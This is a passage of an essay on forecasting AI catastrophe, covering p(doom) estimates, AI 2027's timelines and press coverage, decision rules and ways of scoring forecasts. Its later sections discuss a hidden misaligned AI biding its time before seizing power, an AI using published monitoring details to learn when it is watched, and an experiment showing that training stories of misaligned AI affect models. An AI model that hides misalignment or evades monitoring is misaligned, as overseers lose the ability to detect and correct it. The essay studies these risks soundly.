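People who work on AI often quote their "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI causes a disaster on the largest scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several figures and warned that some people use the term to mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of human control. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10–25%.

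The table sets these beside some of the estimates from earlier sections.

| Who | Probability | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not given | Not given |
| Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | Not given | Not given |
| Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom" | Not given | Not given |
| Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not given | Not given |
| Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover | Not given | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
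| Lifland | 28% | Takeover by misaligned AI | Not given | Someone attempts Plan A from early 2029 |
| Concerned group in the 2023 study | 20% | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | None |
| Sceptics in the same study | 0.12% | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | None |

Musk and the concerned group both say about 20%, but they agree only if Musk had the same event and deadline in mind. Christiano's figure is higher than Lifland's, but Christiano's assumes reckless development while Lifland's assumes a serious attempt at an international slowdown, so the two might agree completely.

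Averaging the figures makes matters worse. If we take the midpoint of each range, the four figures that Axios collected average 38%. Without Yampolskiy's, the average is 17.5%. The 38% also isn't the probability of any specified event, so no outcome could show whether it was accurate.

Such an average also leaves out people who won't give a number. Axios quoted Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust but considers any figure a wild guess. He is the least worried person on the list, but he has no effect on the average. Hinton also calls such numbers guesses, but the average includes him because he gives one.

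A single forecaster can have several values of p(doom). The forecaster in the running example could say 17% for catastrophe by the end of 2035, 23% if AI able to automate AI research arrives by then, or 41% if that AI is misaligned. If we assume, again for illustration, that half of all catastrophes end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 8%. Someone who mistook these answers to four different questions for four experts' answers to the same question might report wide disagreement and an average of 22%, which isn't the forecaster's answer to any of them.

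Readers can sometimes compare figures without converting them exactly. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2050 must give at least 10% to "extinction or loss of control by 2100", because the second event includes the first. Broadening an event or extending its deadline cannot lower its probability. Adding a condition can raise or lower it, so there is no similar rule for comparing Christiano's estimate with Musk's.

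Dates have the same problem. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the second milestone requires businesses to adopt the technology as well as someone to invent it, and that different wordings of the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. A newspaper that described either date as "when AI will overtake us" would be misleading, and one that averaged them would report a date of about 2081, which answers neither question.

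A quoted probability is much more useful when it comes with the date of the forecast, the outcome, and the deadline. "In December 2026, she gave a 17% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control by the end of 2035" is only one sentence, but it is specific enough for another forecaster to answer the same question.

### How AI 2027 became one prediction

*AI 2027* gave readers a wide range of possible dates and two endings, but many remembered only a prediction that AI would take over in 2027. The title made this easy. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median estimate for an explosion in AI progress had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because changing the story "would be annoying" and because it was still his most likely year.

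*AI 2027* includes a later note, dated 22 November 2025, to prevent misunderstandings. It says that the authors don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, and that 2027 was the mode of their forecasts, not the median.

Six weeks afterwards, newspapers reported that the prediction had slipped. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, republished from the *Guardian*, said Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It opens by describing only the race ending, in which superintelligence outwits world leaders and destroys humanity. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* (2026) mentioned the other ending and said that Kokotajlo had never offered the scenario as a prophecy. But it also described the group as backpedalling and gave about 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. On the same day, TechCentral.ie's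 *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave the new date as 2030.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years, though comparing 2027 with 2034 suggests a slip of seven. Several newspapers made that comparison, which mixes two different statistics. Lifland and colleagues explain that the newspapers also mistook a date on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, when the site was using Lifland's inputs. They wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistake.

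Specialists can make a similar mistake. Sarma and colleagues say Kokotajlo's timeline moved from about 2027 to about 2030, but 2027 was no longer his median when the scenario came out.

The forecast soon moved back toward earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In a later update, the group shortened its timelines slightly further. Readers who remembered only the January headlines would have been wrong about the direction of change for most of 2026.

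The newspapers were only partly at fault, because people expect a story called *AI 2027* to be about what will happen in 2027. One reader of Ord's essay asked why the authors hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's. A co-author replied that the scenario was Kokotajlo's view of the future, not a compromise, and that the most likely year was a reasonable choice as long as the authors were open about it. This is a good reason to set the story in 2027, because a compromise date might have matched nobody's idea of how events would unfold, but it does less to justify the title, which reached many people who never read the explanation.

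Ord expects some people to dismiss the authors if 2027 passes without incident. He thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the prediction has failed. He suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out such AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Another reader proposed giving three dates by which the AI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having arrived. American universities already publish their students' test scores in a similar way. The reader who had asked about 2029 and 2030 expected three numbers to confuse most people even more than two.

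### Planning without a headline number

Some planners would rather do without precise probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", especially those nobody is ready for. (Language models wrote most of their report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the work.) They compare AI with a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Governments prepare for such events without first agreeing on how likely they are.

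Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how the chance of an event would change under different policies, and they have two good reasons. First, AGI has never arrived, so forecasters have no track record on it, and arguing over whether its chance is 20% or 25% may be a waste of time. Second, even a correct figure may not help anyone choose what to do. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a new law would raise or lower that chance.

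They advise starting with measures that are useful in every scenario, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Other measures can wait for a sign that they are needed. For example, if AI came to do more than half of AI research, planners who had assumed slow progress should reconsider that assumption. Governments should respond to dangerous abilities as soon as a system has them, but they can delay some policies on jobs until the labour market changes, if they have set up the programmes in advance.

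The payoff table offers some support for this approach. A planner who refused to use probabilities could choose the plan with the best worst case. The emergency measures reduce the risk by only 2 points if AI arrives in 2040, and the long programme doesn't reduce it at all if AI arrives in 2028. Splitting the budget reduces it by at least 7 points in either case, so this planner would choose the split. The split also had the best expected result when the two dates were equally likely.

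But the worst-case rule favours splitting the budget however unlikely one of the dates is. If 2028 had only a 1% chance, splitting the budget would reduce the risk by 9 points on average, while the long programme would reduce it by almost 14. A planner who followed the rule would give up nearly 5 points of risk reduction to guard against that 1% chance.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a version of this danger. A common argument for preparing early is that being unprepared for AI would be far worse than preparing too soon. They accept that this argument has some force but warn that, taken far enough, it could justify almost any amount of spending. Money spent on remote dangers isn't available for present ones, and poorly designed rules can help large companies at the expense of small ones. They recommend looking for measures that do reasonably well across many futures, but even those compete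 for a limited budget, so someone has to decide which to leave out.

Defenders of numbers reply that such a decision implies probabilities anyway. With *p* as the chance that AI arrives in 2028, the expected results of three of the plans are:

Emergency measures: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

Long programme: 14(1 − *p*)

Split budget: 7*p* + 9(1 − *p*)

The long programme is best if *p* is below about 42%, the split is best from there to 70%, and the emergency measures are best above that. A planner who accepts the payoffs and spends everything on emergency measures is acting as if 2028 had at least a 70% chance, and writing that number down lets other people object to it.

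This reply is right that priorities can't be neutral about probabilities, but it is hard to infer the probabilities from the priorities, because people also disagree about how much good each plan would do. One commenter on Ord's essay gave only a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five, but still thought that most people should concentrate on short timelines. The commenter argued that early AI would be more dangerous, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that such work would usually remain useful if AI came later. Someone who knew only this advice would probably overestimate the probability the commenter gave to short timelines. In the table, doubling the results for 2028 would lower the probability above which emergency measures are the best plan from 70% to 54%.

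Ord agrees that governments pay too little attention to the chance that AI will arrive soon, but he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may pay too much. He proposes spreading the work across a community, with some people preparing for AI to arrive next year and others building institutions that will take a decade to build. Deciding how many people should do each still requires at least a rough idea of the odds that AI will arrive soon.

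Rough odds may be enough to choose a plan. Planners who accepted the original table and put the chance of 2028 at 45%, 55% and 65% would all split the budget, so they wouldn't need to agree on a number. A colleague who put it at 30% would prefer the long programme, so that disagreement would be worth discussing.

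## Scoring and revising the forecast as events arrive

A branching forecast describes several futures, but only one of them happens. If a committee like the one in AI 2027 votes to slow down, people can later check what a forecaster expected to follow that vote, but not what the forecaster expected if the committee had voted to keep racing.

### Scoring the branch that happens

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, a forecaster who gave that outcome 100% scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores −1, and one who gave it 25% scores −2. Scores closer to zero are better.

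For a branching forecast, the score splits into a part for the branch and a part for the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a slowdown, and a 90% chance to avoiding catastrophe if there is one. If both happen, the score is:

log₂(0.3) + log₂(0.9) = −1.74 − 0.15 = −1.89

The two parts add up to the total score because the forecaster gave the whole path a probability of 0.3 × 0.9, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Nearly all of the loss comes from the low weight on a slowdown. Someone who gave 60% to a slowdown and only 60% to avoiding catastrophe if a slowdown happened would score −1.47, a better total despite a worse score for the outcome. A report on the results should therefore give both parts of the score.

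The forecaster's estimate of the chance of catastrophe after a race doesn't affect the score, which would be −1.89 whether that estimate was 5% or 95%.

Forecasters get their best expected logarithmic score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes a slowdown has a 30% chance, and says so, should expect to score −0.88 on that question. Saying 50% would guarantee a score of −1.

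A single result is weak evidence of calibration, which is whether events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Suppose one forecaster is well calibrated, while only 70% of an overconfident rival's 90% forecasts come true. A success is only about 1.3 times as likely for the well-calibrated forecaster, so it barely helps to tell them apart. It would typically take about 26 independent forecasts to reach odds of 20 to 1, and superintelligence will supply at most one result.

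A catastrophe may also leave nobody to score the forecast. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares this to a company asking an adviser whether it will go bankrupt next quarter and promising to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt company can't pay, so the adviser does best by putting the risk at zero, whatever it really is.

The surviving record would have the same bias. In the running example, the illustrative chance of catastrophe is 16.6%. If no catastrophe happens, that forecast scores −0.26, and a sceptic who said 0.1% scores almost exactly 0. If one does happen, the scores are −2.6 and −10, but there may be nobody left to record them. The record would therefore favour the sceptic even if 16.6% was the better estimate.

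### When aligned and misaligned AI look the same

People may go years without a catastrophe and still not know whether they are in branch A (aligned) or branch H (hidden misalignment), because a misaligned AI may have good reasons to wait. On AXRP, Lifland said that the AIs in the race ending are "not in a rush" and want to be almost certain that they can survive without people before they act.

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls a version of this the King Lear problem. Lear had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters after seeing only how they treated him while he was king. Developers likewise see how an AI behaves while humans are in control, but can't cleanly test how it would behave if humans were no longer in control.

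Time without a disaster is evidence for A only to the extent that a misaligned AI would have acted by then. Suppose that by the start of 2036, an AI able to automate AI research has been at work for years, there has been no catastrophe, and nobody has found the AI to be misaligned. The table compares the forecast in the running example with that of a forecaster who thinks hidden misalignment is more likely but expects a misaligned AI to wait before acting. The numbers are illustrative and exclude cases where people discover the misalignment late.

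| | Running example | Forecaster who expects a patient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Weight of H | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Chance of catastrophe by the end of 2035 in A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of catastrophe by the end of 2035 in H | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability given to what people have seen | 0.378 | 0.375 |
| Score | −1.41 | −1.42 |
| Chance, in 2036, that the AI is secretly misaligned | 12% | 75% |

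The two forecasters get nearly the same score, but one now thinks the AI is probably safe and the other thinks it is probably misaligned and waiting to act. No score based on public events up to 2036 could settle which of them is right.

The number of opportunities an AI has had to seize power matters more than the number of years that have passed without it doing so. An AI that passed up ten opportunities it knew were real has given people some reason to trust it, and much more reason than one that has spent ten years under close guard.

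### Scoring without the answer

A forecaster can look for earlier events that the branches predict differently and ask to be scored on those. The AI Digest collected forecasts of near-term AI progress in a 2025 survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes as helping to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". Sarma and colleagues suggest also watching for AI that completes multi-week software projects without human help.

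Signs like these mostly help separate O, the residual branch, from the other three. Researchers would get a better indicator for A and H by examining archived models with tools that didn't exist when those models were in use.

A panel of experts could carry out such an examination and rule on the result, but forecasters would then be predicting the panel's ruling. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is secretly misaligned, and expects the panel to catch 40% of misaligned systems and wrongly flag 5% of aligned ones. The chance that the panel rules the system misaligned is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5%. The forecaster should therefore enter 15.5% in the contest, about half their estimate that the system is misaligned. Anyone who read the contest's results as the chance of misalignment would think the risk was lower than the forecaster does.

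Thorough examinations are expensive, but the organisers could promise to examine just a few systems, chosen at random. Lehmann points out that a good scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only a small chance of checking the answer. If the organisers examined only systems that had caused trouble, they would miss misaligned ones that had behaved well so far.

Organisers can also use reciprocal scoring, in which they split skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

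Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on questions that did have answers. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly split the participants into three groups. They told the first that the five forecasts closest to the truth would win $100 each, the second that the prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that the winners would be drawn by lot. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

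| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | 433 | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Prizes for matching the truth | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did about as well as people who tried to match the truth, and both groups did better than people with no reason to be accurate. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, those who tried to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than those who tried to match the truth.

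Karger and colleagues then used the method on questions whose answers nobody could check. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies. The teams largely agreed. Lehmann observes that the exercise shows how to use the method, but not that the answers were right.

The larger experiment also provides weaker support than it seems to. Its participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they probably trusted to be close to the truth. Ordinary participants predicting one another's forecasts might have less reason to be accurate.

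Karger and colleagues themselves worry about laziness, cheating and private information. In their example, three forecasters win a prize if they give the same number for pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all do careful research and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. Each outcome is stable because anyone who gave a different number would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard and expects other careful forecasters to reach the same answer.

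This danger has arisen in similar schemes. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which people earned money according to how their reports compared with other people's. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. A group paid a flat fee reported more truthfully.

Private information may be the most serious problem for AI forecasts. An engineer who has seen worrying results inside a company should ignore them when predicting outsiders who haven't. Large teams help, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But outsiders' chances of finding a company secret aren't independent, so they may all miss it.

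Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that may end at random after any forecast. The market pays most participants according to how close their forecasts were to the last one, made by someone who had seen all the earlier forecasts. This gives people a reason to share what they know. But the last forecast can't reflect evidence that would separate A from H if that evidence never reaches anyone in the market.

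All these schemes reward agreement, and a hidden misaligned AI would try to make everyone agree that it was safe. The schemes are therefore more useful for getting forecasters to work hard than for finding out who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend them as a supplement to ordinary scoring, and think the exercise would be worthwhile even if it only improved forecasts one to five years ahead.

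### The record of AI 2027

AI 2027 made many predictions that people could check within months. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
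| The leading company earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the group combined its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%.

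This score measures whether the scenario's timeline was too fast or too slow. It isn't a logarithmic score and doesn't measure whether the team was overconfident, because most of the predictions were single values without probabilities. The graders had also written the predictions, and some were too vague to grade strictly. For example, one reader took "frequently updated" models to mean models retrained daily or weekly, and gave that prediction a lower grade than the team did.

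In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. It had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the software test, so only part of the rise may reflect faster progress. It called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", because China didn't appear to have merged its AI projects as the story predicted. The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The group wondered whether it had chosen a poor survey to measure this, which is a good reason to choose measures carefully in advance.

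The AI Futures Project has also published how its AGI forecasts changed. The table gives its record of each forecaster's median and the change it reported in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
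| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier | About 18 months earlier |

In April the AI Futures Project explained that AI's coding abilities had improved faster than it expected. Kokotajlo had thought the length of coding tasks AI could handle was doubling every five and a half months, and now thought it was doubling every four months. The end-of-2028 median he gave Rodriguez and Cox in July isn't in the table because it is for a different milestone, the full automation of AI research.

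A forecaster can change a forecast without having made a mistake, and some changes should happen even without news. For example, someone who always gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the next year will always put the median about three years away, so the median date moves a year later with each year that AGI doesn't arrive. A long run of large changes in one direction is more suspicious, because it suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and 2025, which might reflect slow reactions or several years of surprising progress. Since then, both forecasters' estimates have moved in both directions.

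*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) describes a prediction market designed by the economist Robin Hanson, in which a trader who changes the market's forecast receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Raising the forecast probability of a slowdown from 30% to 45% would earn 0.58 points if the slowdown happened and lose 0.35 if it didn't. A forecaster could score each revision the same way to see which ones had helped.

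In August 2026, the group's forecasters agreed to change the question they were answering. Some had been allowing for a possible slowdown and others hadn't. All their dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but nobody will be able to score them if governments do slow AI down.

### What the record reveals about the endings

All the predictions the group has graded so far are about events before the committee votes in October 2027, so they belong to both endings. If the race and slowdown endings predict the same revenue in 2025, a correct prediction doesn't change the odds between them. The group works out how fast events are moving compared with the story and then adjusts the dates, which doesn't change the weights of the endings.

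The record is still slightly informative, mainly because of the mistakes. A smaller gap between American companies would leave the leader less time to spend on safety, which makes a slowdown by one company less likely. China's slower awakening might make it easier for the United States to pause. Slower progress gives people more time to notice problems. But each of these inferences depends on how companies and governments would react, and none is much evidence about whether the AI would be aligned.

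To learn which ending is more likely, forecasters would have to grade other predictions, such as whether companies delay a model when their own staff report warning signs. AI 2027 made few such predictions for 2025 and 2026.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can influence the events it predicts by changing what people do. AI 2027 reached millions of readers, and Kokotajlo testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. If warnings like these lead to a slowdown, they will have made the race ending less likely. They could also make it more likely by persuading officials that their country has to win.

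As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every two percentage points of published risk lead to enough precautions to remove one point of real risk. Publishing 30% would lower the real risk to 15%, which makes the forecast wrong. Publishing 20% would lower it to 20%, so that forecast would be right:

0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20

But a forecaster who published the lower figure to be accurate would make the risk five percentage points higher than if they had published 30%. Forecasters would do better to publish a conditional forecast, such as "30% if nobody takes further precautions", and state separately how likely people are to take them. If the warning works, nobody will be able to test the 30% figure, and the forecaster may look like an alarmist.

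Writing about misaligned AI could itself make AI misaligned. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including stories in which AIs betray people, and might learn to behave like those AIs.

In January 2026, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues) reported the first controlled experiment on this. The researchers compared four fairly small language models of 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

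The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. They had based the artificial documents on 2,671 of these, which came from articles and other sources. They held out the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether the effects extended to situations the documents didn't cover. One situation came from the passage of AI 2027 in which Agent-4 works out how to align its successor to itself.

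| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations from articles | Misaligned choices, situations from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples made the models slightly worse, but only in situations like those in the documents. Adding good examples helped far more, and the benefit spread to new situations.

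All four models then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, although bad examples had a lasting effect when the researchers added them only near the end of the initial training.

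The models were far less capable than leading systems and chose only between two written options. A model that picks the right answer in such a test might behave differently when it has real power. Leading companies also use much more extensive later training, which could weaken these effects.

The AI Futures Project had already replied to the worry in 2025 in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which argues that later training shapes an AI's values much more than its initial reading does. As evidence, it points out that Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents about Claude cheating at tasks. Claude cheated more, but further training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

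The reply adds that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of text about AI, and that companies could leave such stories out of the training data. If bad stories can make AI worse, companies could also write a million good ones, which should make it better.

The later experiment supports much of this reply. Good stories helped, and bad ones did little lasting harm in the main comparison. The researchers had to add millions of documents to get these effects, so a single scenario probably makes no measurable difference. But the experiment counts against the claim that the initial training text hardly matters, because a gap of 25 percentage points remained after the later training. Removing most discussion of AI also led to an improvement, which suggests that all the writing about AI together may do some harm, even if no single story does.

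Published warning signs may be a bigger problem than published stories. A forecaster who wants to tell A from H has to name the signs that would separate them in advance, so that nobody can change the test afterwards, but a future AI may read the list. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed accounts of how researchers monitor an AI's reasoning could help the AI work out when they are watching, and that developers may need to filter out such material. Forecasters could instead give the details to a trusted third party and publish them only after the test.
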